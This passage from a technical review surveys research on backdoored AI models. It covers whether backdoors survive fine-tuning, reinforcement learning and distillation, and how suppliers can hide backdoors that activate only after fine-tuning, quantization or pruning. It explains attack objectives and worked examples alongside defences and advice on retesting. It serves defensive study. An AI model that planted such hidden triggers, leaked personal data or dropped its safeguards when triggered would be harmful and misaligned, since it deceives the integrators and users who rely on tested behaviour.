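If no reinforcement learning task contains the trigger, the model never tries the planted command, so the reward cannot discourage it. This would explain why the rates in the last column barely differ from those beside them. The size of the updates may also matter. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate for reinforcement learning that was one hundredth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, and ran far fewer steps, so reinforcement learning probably changed the weights much less. A developer who trains on a much larger scale, as Cursor did with Composer 2, might see a different result.

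In a few cases the attack success rate rose. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work, the rate rose during reinforcement learning from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model, and from 34% to 42% for the prepared backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. Each rate comes from 100 inputs, so increases of this size could be partly chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in a supplementary experiment is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues do not know what causes the increases.

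Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found the same stability at a much higher attack success rate in *Malice in Agentland*. Their agent handled customer-service requests in a simulated shop, and its backdoor made it leak the user's personal information. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. Over three passes through the tasks, its success rate on ordinary work rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The run started from the backdoored model with no clean fine-tuning first, so it tests reinforcement learning alone.

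The best-known earlier result is from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues studied language models with a backdoor that made them write code with security flaws. According to Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the triggered behaviour became slightly more frequent, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a result of the model's improved ability. They also tried adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to train against it. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), these experiments suggest that such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

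### When fine-tuning does remove a backdoor

Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor, and some show it clearly. The latent backdoor that Yao and colleagues planted at layer 14 of a 16-layer face-recognition network worked almost every time if the integrator froze the first 14 layers. If fine-tuning changed any layer before the 14th, which the attack was not designed to withstand, its success rate fell to 0%.

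Yao and colleagues recommend tuning more layers, the only effective defence of the four they tried. But with the same amount of training data, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell as they tuned more layers, because a large network can memorise a small dataset instead of learning from it. An integrator with little data of its own may therefore find it hard to retrain the whole network without losing accuracy.

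*Poison-then-Hide* reports that earlier attacks on image encoders often drop to success rates of 1% to 3% when the integrator fine-tunes every layer on images quite different from those used in pretraining.

The most optimistic work is *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022), which tested six attacks on image classifiers. One of them, BadEncoder, succeeded 99.8% of the time on a ten-class task when its encoder was frozen, but only 12.7% of the time after the whole network was tuned for a single pass through the data. With ten equally common classes, a classifier without a backdoor would give the target label to about 10% of images, so hardly any of the backdoor was left. This defence requires no extra training, because the integrator would have tuned the model anyway.

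Researchers also gave backdoored classifiers a new output layer and fine-tuned them for a different set of classes. Since the original target label was gone, they measured how often triggered images still ended up together in one class. For the backdoor from *BadNets*, this rate fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one pass of fine-tuning and to about 20% after twenty.

But ordinary fine-tuning failed in the third setting Sha and colleagues tested, where the integrator keeps the supplier's classes and fine-tunes on a clean copy of the supplier's training data. One backdoor, whose trigger was a faint image blended into the whole picture, still worked 97.8% of the time after 100 passes. To remove it, they had to design a special learning-rate schedule, which makes this deliberate backdoor removal rather than ordinary adaptation.

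### Frozen layers and learning rate

The experiments disagree less than their main results suggest, because the integrator's training changes the weights that the backdoor uses more in some experiments than in others. At the extreme, the integrator freezes those weights, so training cannot remove what they encode.

Cui and colleagues measured the effect in a language model of 1.5 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made the model refuse to classify film reviews, and chose its trigger so that clean training would tend to preserve it. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics and programming in three ways:

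| Fine-tuning on new tasks | Attack success rate | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67% | 80.8% |
| All weights, with some film reviews mixed in | 100% | 87.8% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% |

The last two are standard ways to stop a model forgetting what it already knows, and they preserved the backdoor along with the skill. Tuning all the weights on new tasks weakened both. An integrator who wants to keep a pretrained model's abilities, which is usually why it chose the model, therefore has a reason to train in ways that also protect a backdoor. (Freezing had its own price here, because the model learned to program badly, solving only 9.8% of the test problems against about 46% with either of the other methods.)

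Low-rank adaptation leaves the supplier's weights unchanged but adds a trained correction to the output of the layers it is applied to. If the integrator corrects the early layers, Yao and colleagues' argument about frozen layers does not apply. The backdoor may still survive, because a correction trained on clean data might barely affect triggered inputs.

Learning rate has a similar effect. In the setting where ordinary fine-tuning had failed, Sha and colleagues found that a low learning rate left the attack success rate high after 100 passes. At ten times that rate, the backdoor faded gradually over the 100 passes, and at a thousand times that rate, it disappeared within one. High rates also reduced accuracy on clean images. Integrators usually fine-tune at low rates to avoid damaging the model they downloaded.

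### The integrator's data

The data determines the direction and size of the clean gradient. If a model already fits its training data well, the gradient is close to zero and fine-tuning barely moves the weights. This may be why the blended-image backdoor survived 100 passes over the classifier's original training data.

Zhan and colleagues saw something similar. They continued to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor, whose attack success rate was then 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered it only to 17%, and a further 800 to 16%. When they instead used 4,871 records that the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% over 3,100 updates. The new data seems to have made the difference, but the runs also differed in other ways. The new records came from failed attempts at solving problems, while the original ones came from successful attempts, and the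 run on new data was longer. The researchers also did not measure whether the model still performed its task well afterwards.

Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoored web-browsing model on the supplier's training dataset with every poisoned example removed, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. For customer service, the rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general software use. These backdoors were probably very strong, since the supplier had poisoned a quarter of the web-browsing training examples and half of the customer service ones. An integrator should not expect them to behave like the weaker backdoors in the coding agents.

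Fine-tuning on a clean version of the supplier's dataset does sometimes remove a backdoor, though not reliably. In two of the three small language models that Cui and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on clean film reviews cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 46% to 0% and from 87% to 4%. The supplier had planted the backdoor using the same collection of reviews.

A backdoor may also survive fine-tuning better if the supplier's and integrator's data overlap. In an earlier version of their coding experiment, Zhan and colleagues divided the data less strictly, so some of it appeared on both sides. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor succeeded 40% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% in the stricter version, and 49% of the time in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 8%. The two versions also used somewhat different data to plant the backdoor,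 so overlap may not explain the whole difference. Still, integrators who fine-tune on popular public datasets should assume that a supplier can obtain them too.

The same fine-tuning procedure can affect different backdoors differently. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments in which they fine-tuned an agent that already had one backdoor to install a second, with a known trigger. This is not ordinary clean fine-tuning, but it shows what later training can do to an earlier backdoor. The training erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived in full or in part, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new behaviour. In that last case, someone who tested only for the original harmful action would wrongly conclude that the model now ignored the trigger.

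### The supplier's foresight

The supplier can anticipate the integrator's choices. Kurita and colleagues were the first to do this with the gradient formula, using the language model BERT. They assumed that the supplier knew the task but not the integrator's settings or, in the harder case, its data. Their method added a penalty whenever the backdoor and clean gradients pointed in opposing directions, and it estimated the clean gradient from a public dataset for a similar task.

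They tested this by fine-tuning all of BERT's weights to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was meant to make negative sentences come out as positive. When the supplier had used longer film reviews as its substitute data, an ordinary backdoor worked on 14.5% of triggered sentences and the prepared one on 99.8%. A clean model got 4.2% of them wrong. The ordinary version also lowered accuracy on clean sentences from 92.9% to 83.1%, while the prepared version scored 92.7%. Preparation made little difference to the attack with the other two substitute datasets, restaurant and product reviews, because the ordinary backdoor already worked 100% of the time.

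Cui and colleagues' method, P-Trojan, instead chooses the trigger so that the gradients align before the supplier plants the backdoor. In all three of their models, the backdoor kept a success rate of 99% to 100% through fine-tuning on clean film reviews and then on mathematics and programming with film reviews mixed in. But the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and the protection has limits, since the success rate was 67% when the integrator left out the film reviews. Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7-billion-weight coding agent, using the less strictly divided data. After fine-tuning, its success rate was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own prepared version. Combining P-Trojan with their own method gave 100%.

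Sha and colleagues found that fine-tuning is enough to remove a backdoor, but none of the attacks they removed was designed to survive tuning of the whole network. TransTroj was, and it survives the kind of training that defeats BadEncoder. An integrator that fine-tunes every weight on plenty of new data will probably weaken, and may remove, a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive this, but it can't tell from the training whether the supplier designed the backdoor to survive. A supplier can even design a backdoor that does nothing until the integrator fine-tunes the model.

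## Can a backdoor appear only after the integrator adapts the model?

Yes, a supplier can release a checkpoint whose trigger has no effect until the integrator fine-tunes or compresses the model. The integrator can activate the backdoor this way even with clean data and standard tools. Researchers have built such *adaptation-activated backdoors* for image and language models, though several work only if the supplier roughly guesses how the integrator will adapt the model.

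A latent backdoor can also look inactive at release, but only because the model has no output for the target class. In an adaptation-activated backdoor, the supplier has trained the released model not to show the planted behaviour.

### Choosing weights for where they will move

Write θ for the released weights and *A*(θ) for the weights after the integrator has adapted them. The supplier wants θ to ignore the trigger and *A*(θ) to respond to it. It doesn't know *A*, which depends on the integrator's data and settings, so it uses a simulation *S*, such as a short fine-tuning run on public data. It then looks for weights that minimise

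hiding loss(θ) + λ · backdoor loss(*S*(θ))

The hiding loss is low when the released model behaves like a model without a backdoor. The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the planted response after simulated fine-tuning, and λ sets how much the backdoor loss counts. The supplier only has to find weights for which fine-tuning brings the planted behaviour back, without working out how it does so.

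Such weights can exist because clean training steps can lower the backdoor loss while the backdoor is still inactive. Suppose the backdoor loss is 5.0 at release, so the planted response has a probability of 0.7%. If each of 450 clean steps lowers the loss by 0.01, the loss ends at 0.5 and the probability rises to 61%. The gradients change during real training, so the supplier simulates a run of many steps.

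### Language models

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) applied this principle to language models. The researchers simulated fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions and answers. They also required the planted behaviour to appear after small random changes to the weights, to stand in for the fine-tuning runs they could not simulate. Adding the random changes made the attack about 2.5 times as successful on average across fine-tuning settings, but using them without the simulation achieved nothing.

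In Gloaguen and colleagues' main experiments, fine-tuning switches on the hidden behaviour for every user, with no trigger needed in the input, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense. They also made a version in which the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a keyword.

One planted behaviour was to mention a fast-food brand in answers to unrelated questions. The table gives the share of answers that did so.

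| Integrator's fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Models without the backdoor never exceeded 0.1% when fine-tuned on the same data. Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the behaviour, probably because it trains the model to answer everyday questions normally, which is the opposite of what the supplier planted.

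A second version removed a model's safeguards. As released, the altered 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the honest model's 4.4%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it complied with 94.7% of them, compared with 24.2% for the honest model. The comparison is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens safeguards, and the honest model complied with 42.7% of them after fine-tuning on programming.

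The attack depends heavily on the integrator's choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to them. With their default settings and medical data, the advertising rate in the smaller Llama model averaged 43.6% over five runs. It fell to 8.8% with low-rank adaptation, 4.8% with one fifth of the learning rate, 0.6% with a doubled learning rate, and 0.4% with plain gradient descent in place of the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). On programming and mathematics data, the rate was no higher than 4% with any of these four changes. However, if thousands of people download a model, its supplier does not need the attack to work in every copy.

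The altered models were also somewhat worse. Phi-2's score on a science-question benchmark fell from 76.3 to 66.5, a drop that an integrator might notice by comparing it with the original model. A supplier could distract from this by making the model better at something else. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version that scored 6% higher than its base model on a Galician-language benchmark and, after fine-tuning, included advertising in up to 92.3% of answers. Simulating fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, and they tested no model with more than 3 billion weights.

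They also exposed the behaviour without fine-tuning. Storing the released 1-billion-weight model at 4-bit precision raised the advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, and adding enough random noise to the weights raised it to 99.1%. Storing it at 8 bits had no effect. An integrator could therefore test a copy of a checkpoint after storing it at 4 bits or adding noise to its weights, though for the keyword version the test would presumably have to include the keyword.

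### Image models and an unknown task

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a trigger in the input. The researchers altered the image-and-text model CLIP while simulating fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They optimised the weights and a faint trigger pattern together, and one term in the objective kept the released model's outputs close to those of clean CLIP.

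Acting as the integrator, they then fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation on five other collections, including pictures of food, flowers and pets. The attack success rate rose from between 0.1% and 0.6% before fine-tuning to between 99.2% and 99.7% afterwards. In a separate test on everyday objects, it was still 96.5% when they fine-tuned every weight. Without the simulation, the released model responded to 85% of triggered images before any fine-tuning, so the simulation was essential for hiding the backdoor.

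Li and colleagues say that the supplier needs no knowledge of the later task, but their tests favoured the attack in two ways. The target was always the first class in the integrator's dataset, but a supplier who knew nothing about the task would have to guess a class in that dataset. The integrator also had only 16 training pictures per class, which may have changed the model less than a full dataset would.

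### *Poison-then-Hide*

*Poison-then-Hide* tests the harder case in which the integrator fine-tunes every weight on a large dataset. In return, it assumes a better-informed supplier, who can anticipate the type of task and the target class well enough to collect some similar labelled pictures. The attack has three stages:

1. The supplier fine-tunes several copies of an honest encoder to stand in for integrators' models. It then searches for a faint pattern that makes these copies choose the target class but has no such effect on the original.
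2. It trains the encoder on the honest task and the backdoor together. This is meant to make both depend on the same features, so that clean fine-tuning has difficulty erasing one without the other.
3. It trains the encoder to stop responding to the trigger, with penalties for changing anything else, and releases the result.

The clearest result is for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on remote-sensing images in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target class. The attack success rate was 99.5% after the second stage but 0.01% in the released model. Fine-tuning all the weights on clean data raised it to 87.1%, and clean accuracy was 92.9%.

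The 0.01% is weaker evidence of concealment than it appears, because the released model classified only 2.1% of ordinary remote-sensing images correctly, about the same as random guessing. If a model cannot yet do the task, its labels are poor evidence of whether its internal features still respond to the trigger.

The other tasks gave more mixed results. The last column shows the best of the earlier attacks that also aim for a chosen class.

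| Integrator's task and network | Success rate at release | After clean fine-tuning | Best earlier attack, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing, ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| Remote sensing, CLIP | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 7.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Tumour detection, ResNet-50 | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Tumour detection, CLIP | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

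The new method had a large advantage on remote sensing. With CLIP, the three earlier attacks reached about 2%, roughly the rate at which a model without a backdoor would choose any one of 45 classes. On house numbers, the new method did no better than Hibernated Backdoor, a 2022 attack that trains a model so that its clean and backdoor gradients align.

The tumour figures look high partly because there are only two classes, and the target, "no tumour", is correct for about half the images. *Poison-then-Hide* therefore also reports a stricter rate, which counts only images that the trigger moved from "tumour" to "no tumour". On ResNet-50, with images from a hospital outside the training data, this rate was 71.8%, compared with 63.3% for the best earlier attack.

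The attack can fail even when the supplier correctly guesses the integrator's task. In one experiment, the supplier prepared the attack on photographs of house numbers. When the integrator also fine-tuned on house numbers, the trigger made the model classify 45.2% of eligible images as the target digit. When the integrator instead fine-tuned on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rate was 0.04%, even though the ten classes were the same and the model reached 99.4% accuracy.

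The attack still worked when the change in the images was smaller. When the supplier and integrator used different remote-sensing collections, the strict rate was 87.5% for ResNet-50 and 48.9% for CLIP. The integrator's data can also remove the backdoor by chance. The success rate fell to zero when that data included correctly labelled copies of all the pictures the supplier had poisoned.

Low-rank adaptation has been tested in only one run, on house numbers, with a success rate of 55.0%. *Poison-then-Hide* did not test Dormant Backdoor, so the two methods' results are hard to compare. Several existing defences failed against *Poison-then-Hide*, although one designed for CLIP worked. The paper also does not explain why clean fine-tuning restores the response. Its mathematical appendix only gives conditions under which an integrator's model will behave like the supplier's simulated ones.

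### Quantization

A supplier can anticipate compression more easily than fine-tuning, because compression often follows a public procedure that uses none of the integrator's data. Quantization, a form of compression, rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values (16 at 4 bits).

Suppose a model has two weights, 0.16 and 0.26, and quantization rounds each to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The model's output for ordinary inputs depends on the difference between the weights, which is 0.10. When the trigger is present, the output depends on their sum, and the model gives the planted response if the sum is above 0.45. At full precision the sum is 0.42, so the trigger has no effect. After quantization the weights are 0.2 and 0.3. The difference is still 0.10, but the sum is now 0.50, so the trigger produces the planted response.

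When quantization rounds weights to one decimal place, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. A supplier can hide a backdoor by training a model that misbehaves when quantized, then shifting the weights within their rounding ranges until the full-precision version behaves well, which leaves the quantized version unchanged.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated this on ten-class image classifiers. The attack success rate was 9% to 29% at full precision and 96% to 100% after 4-bit quantization, with no loss of accuracy. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) produced the effect with the default settings of two standard tools for putting models on phones. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the *Qu-ANTI-zation* attack and measured a success rate above 90% at 8 bits, which is much milder compression.

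The early attacks did not work on the more complicated rounding schemes that language models often use. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a family of formats that people commonly use to run language models on their own computers, and tested it on three models and nine variants of the format. Quantization increased the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, planted content by 85.0 and refusals of harmless requests by 30.1.

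An honest repackager could therefore activate a backdoor that the original supplier had hidden, and a safety evaluation of the full-precision model would not have detected it.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) proposes a defence that uses the rounding errors. The integrator quantizes the model once, records how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction before quantizing again. In the two-weight example, each weight moved up by 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from the original weights gives 0.12 and 0.22, which round to 0.1 and 0.2. Their difference is still 0.10, but their sum is now 0.3 and the trigger no longer works.

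The defence cut attack success rates to near zero in tests on image classifiers and suppressed the planted behaviour in language models. However, the integrator has to choose how far to shift the weights. Yang and colleagues assume that the integrator doesn't know the trigger, yet their procedure selects the shift with the lowest attack success rate, which nobody can measure without triggered examples. Without such examples, the integrator can check only that accuracy hasn't dropped. The method also isn't meant for ordinary backdoors that are active at full precision, or for cases where the attacker controls the quantization software.

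Quantization software can itself plant a backdoor. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this solely by choosing which weights to round up or down. A republisher could do the same to an honest developer's model, and testing the developer's original would not reveal the backdoor.

### Pruning

Pruning sets a model's least important weights to zero so that the model needs fewer resources to run. A supplier can estimate which weights these will be. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues trained unwanted behaviour into weights that pruning would probably keep, then cancelled it by training a small number of weights that pruning would probably remove. When the integrator prunes the model, this correction is lost and the unwanted behaviour appears.

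They tested five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and the three pruning methods offered by vLLM, a popular program for running such models. As in most of Gloaguen and colleagues' work, the attacks needed no trigger in the input. Before pruning, the altered models behaved much like the originals, and one complied with fewer harmful requests than its original (2.0% against 7.3%). After pruning, the highest rates were 95.7% for complying with harmful requests, 98.7% for refusing harmless ones and 99.5% for inserting a chosen word.

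The results varied widely with the pruning method. In one Llama model, the chosen word appeared in 98.8% of answers when a method called Wanda removed half the weights. With another method, SparseGPT, it appeared in 34.0% of answers, and in 4.7% when SparseGPT removed two of every four neighbouring weights. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to keep the model's internal values close to their original values, which may restore some of the correction.

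Quantizing a pruned model did little to reduce the behaviour. Fine-tuning it on general instructions did not restore its safeguards, but adding examples of refused harmful requests brought the rate of the behaviour close to zero within five training steps. This remedy requires the integrator to know what kind of behaviour to correct.

### Merging

Integrators also combine models by adding their weights together. If fine-tuning changed two copies of the same weights *W*₀ by Δ₁ and Δ₂, a merged model might have the weights *W*₀ + *a*Δ₁ + *b*Δ₂, where *a* and *b* set the proportions. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which adding or subtracting such changes added or removed skills. A backdoor planted during fine-tuning is part of the change too, so merging carries over a scaled copy of it.

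Suppose a backdoor works when an internal score exceeds 0.45. The score is 0.1 in the starting model, and the tampered model's Δ₁ adds 0.6. At *a* = 0.5, the merged model scores 0.4 and the trigger fails. At *a* = 0.75, it scores 0.55 and the trigger works. A supplier that expected merging could plant a stronger backdoor to allow for the dilution. Weight changes in real networks don't combine this simply, so the example shows how a backdoor could survive merging but not how often one would.

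### Testing on arrival

Suppose an integrator tests a checkpoint when it arrives, then fine-tunes it and quantizes it to 4 bits. Users will run the modified model, not the one that was tested. The test could have found a backdoor that was already active, and it provides a baseline for later comparison, but a good result cannot rule out behaviour that fine-tuning or quantization activates.

The integrator therefore needs to test again after the last change to the weights, in the format it will deploy. A test in a similar format can miss a backdoor, since the altered Llama model produced advertising at 4 bits but not at 8. If the integrator later makes a smaller version for cheaper hardware, it needs to test that version too.

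Retesting works best for behaviour that needs no trigger, such as advertising or refusing harmless requests, because this behaviour shows up in ordinary answers. The backdoors in *Dormant Backdoor* and *Poison-then-Hide* still respond only to their triggers after fine-tuning, so the integrator could miss them even if it tests the exact model it deploys.

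## Does a backdoor pass to a model distilled from the compromised one?

It can, but distillation blocks many backdoors. The student normally learns only from how the teacher responds to the integrator's prompts. If the trigger is a rare word that never occurs in those prompts, the backdoor usually doesn't pass. It may pass if the trigger consists of common words, if some prompts contain the trigger, or if the supplier prepared the teacher for distillation.

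### What the student copies

The integrator runs a set of prompts through the teacher and trains the student to reproduce one or more of the following:

- *Text.* The student trains on the answers the teacher wrote. This needs only black-box access.
- *Output probabilities.* A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The student learns to match all these probabilities.
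- *Internal features.* The student learns to match values inside the teacher's layers, which requires white-box access.

A common training penalty for the second method, at each position in the text, is

penalty = sum over all tokens *v* of *q*(*v*) · log[*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)]

where *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for the token and *p*(*v*) is the student's. The penalty is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. A token with a probability of 0.2% therefore affects training even if the teacher never writes it, while a student that trains on text receives only the tokens the teacher chose.

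If no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher should not produce the planted response, whichever distillation method the integrator uses. But planting a backdoor can slightly change how the teacher handles ordinary prompts, and the student can copy that change. A student trained on the teacher's text is exposed to the change only if it alters the teacher's wording. Training on the teacher's output probabilities exposes the student to smaller changes, and training on its internal features can expose the student to changes that never affect the output. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) describes a feature-based attack in which the trigger pushes some of the teacher's neurons towards a fixed value and the student learns the same behaviour.

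### Rare triggers

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six language models with existing backdoors meant to make them comply with harmful requests. They used Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and trained the students on the backdoored models' output probabilities. With the trigger present, none of the students complied with more than 5.7% of harmful requests. The trigger words occurred in at most about 1% of the instructions, so the students had almost nothing to learn the backdoor from.

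Five of these results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the teachers complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests. The sixth is more convincing because its teacher complied with 93.3% and its student with 2.0%.

Earlier work on images found the same pattern. In *INK* (2023), four standard backdoors mostly failed to reach the student, but a backdoor triggered by natural features of images worked about as well in the student as in the teacher. Ordinary training images can have these features, and the teacher then gives the student wrong answers for those images. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) states that, in its attack setting, the backdoor passes to the student only if the trigger occurs naturally in the clean distillation data.

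### Distilling image encoders

These failures suggested that distillation might serve as a defence. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested this on encoders with the BadEncoder backdoor. They first fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on a small set of clean images, equal to 5% of its pretraining data, and used the result as the teacher. The student then learned to match which parts of an image the teacher's layers responded to. These are averages over three classification tasks:

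| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored encoder | 75.9% | 99.2% |
| Teacher, after clean fine-tuning | 68.0% | 21.6% |
| Student that started as a copy of the backdoored encoder | 69.5% | 27.5% |
| Student that started from random weights | 70.2% | 17.5% |
| Student first trained on the clean images | 68.8% | 15.3% |

Most of the drop in attack success rate came from fine-tuning the teacher, before any distillation. Distillation then lowered the rate a little further, except when the student started with the backdoored weights. The method was less effective against one newer attack, whose success rate fell only from 52% to 41%, while two others ended near 10%.

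### Triggers made of common words

A supplier can get a backdoor to pass to the student even if the full trigger rarely appears in the distillation data. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several words that are each common in distillation datasets but seldom occur together. Many prompts contain one of the words but few contain the full trigger, so the teacher behaves normally while the integrator collects its answers.

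Each word on its own makes the planted response slightly more probable. Suppose the odds of the teacher starting that response are normally 1 to 8,000, and each of three trigger words multiplies them by 20. With one word in the prompt, the odds are 1 to 400, so an integrator reading 1,000 such answers would find the planted response two or three times. A student that matches probabilities receives the twentyfold increase in every one of those answers. If it learns the effect of each word separately, the three words together bring its odds to 1 to 1, even if it never saw them in the same prompt. (Effects in a real network need not multiply so neatly.)

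An experiment by De Muri and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed every Alpaca instruction that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The student's backdoor grew stronger as the instructions returned, and most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word.

The supplier has to guess which data the integrator will use for distillation. The table gives attack success rates for students with 3 billion weights, distilled from a teacher with 8 billion. Each column covers a different dataset.

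| Data the supplier planned for | General instructions | Real conversations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23.9% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| The above and conversations | 13.8% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| The above and programming | 16.9% | 59.9% | 36.9% |

In the main experiment, models distilled from a teacher without the backdoor complied with about 10% of harmful requests, so the two lowest compliance rates are no evidence that the backdoor passed to the student. Planning the attack for more datasets generally made it more effective, but weakened it on general instructions.

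In some other pairs of models, distillation damaged the student's safeguards without passing on much of a backdoor. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher complied with 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it. When the planted behaviour was answering in French, the student in the same pair did so 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. The French backdoor passed almost intact between models from different developers.

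### Text compared with probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared text and probabilities directly. They planted a backdoor that made the teacher refuse harmless requests, then distilled it using either 3,000 general questions or 3,000 prompts asking it to continue a list of numbers. No prompt was poisoned. They tried four triggers (one made of common words, a rare word and two arbitrary numbers) on four students. These are the average refusal rates on triggered prompts:

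| Distillation prompts | Student copies text | Student copies probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| General questions | 1.3% | 31.0% |

The models refused 2.2% of triggered prompts before distillation, so training on text did not measurably pass on the backdoor. Training on probabilities produced refusal rates as high as 85.5%, for the common-word trigger in a Gemma model.

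Text did pass on other effects of a teacher's training. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on a set of science questions, then trained a small student only on number lists the teacher generated. The student's score on similar questions rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, whereas number lists from an ordinary teacher lowered it to 47.4%. The researchers suggest that such fine-tuning changes the teacher's output broadly, but a backdoor changes it very little while the trigger is absent.

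Their results for rare triggers conflict with those of De Muri and colleagues. Students trained on general questions and their teachers' probabilities refused 6.5% to 46% of prompts containing the rare word or one of the numbers. These teachers had much stronger backdoors than most of the six earlier ones, and refusing may be easier to learn than complying with harmful requests. Most of the results also come from a single training run. An integrator that copies probabilities therefore can't rely on a trigger's rarity for protection.

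### When some prompts contain the trigger

Triggered prompts can enter the distillation data if the integrator collects prompts from public sources or uses a dataset that the supplier published with the model. This gives the attacker more influence than the supply-chain threat model normally allows, but the attacker doesn't have to write the answers, because the backdoored teacher generates them.

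Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, studied a newer method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, the attack success rate was 89.2%, compared with 56.7% for training on the teacher's text and 61.7% for training on its probabilities for that text. The false trigger rate was higher too, at 15.8%, and varied widely between runs. In other pairs of models, with the trigger in only 0.5% of prompts, success rates ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%.

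Removing harmful answers from the student's own writing didn't stop the backdoor. Its transfer depended on the difference between the teacher's probabilities for a triggered prompt and for the same prompt without the trigger. When Fu and colleagues replaced both sets of probabilities with their average, the backdoor almost disappeared.

One defence against passing on a backdoor through distillation replaces the uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms. Wherever this changes the teacher's probabilities too much, the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for the rewritten prompt instead. This cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. Because the method leaves common words alone, it would presumably miss triggers made of common words.

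### Inherited from the teacher, or learned from the prompts?

A student trained on prompts containing a backdoor's trigger may learn the backdoor from those examples instead of inheriting it. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these two possibilities. Their backdoor made the model refuse any request containing the trigger, a rare two-letter string. They distilled teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families into smaller students using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger.

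They also tested every model with six other two-letter strings, because a model that refuses whenever it meets an odd string has learned something different from the planted rule. *Selectivity* measures the difference:

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the six control strings

In one case, Qwen teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of prompts with a control string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% of prompts with the trigger and 19% with a control string, a selectivity of −0.03. The students refused only 12% of unmodified prompts, so they were responding to odd strings in general. Without the control strings, they would have seemed to have a weak version of the backdoor.

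Sumit and colleagues then trained comparison students without any teacher, on the same prompts with human-written answers. The 150 triggered prompts came with the planted refusal as their answer. When the trigger was always at the end of the prompt, the students had these selectivities:

| Student | Distilled from backdoored teacher | Trained without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.91 | 0.89 |
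| Gemma, 1 billion weights | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.51 | 0.01 |

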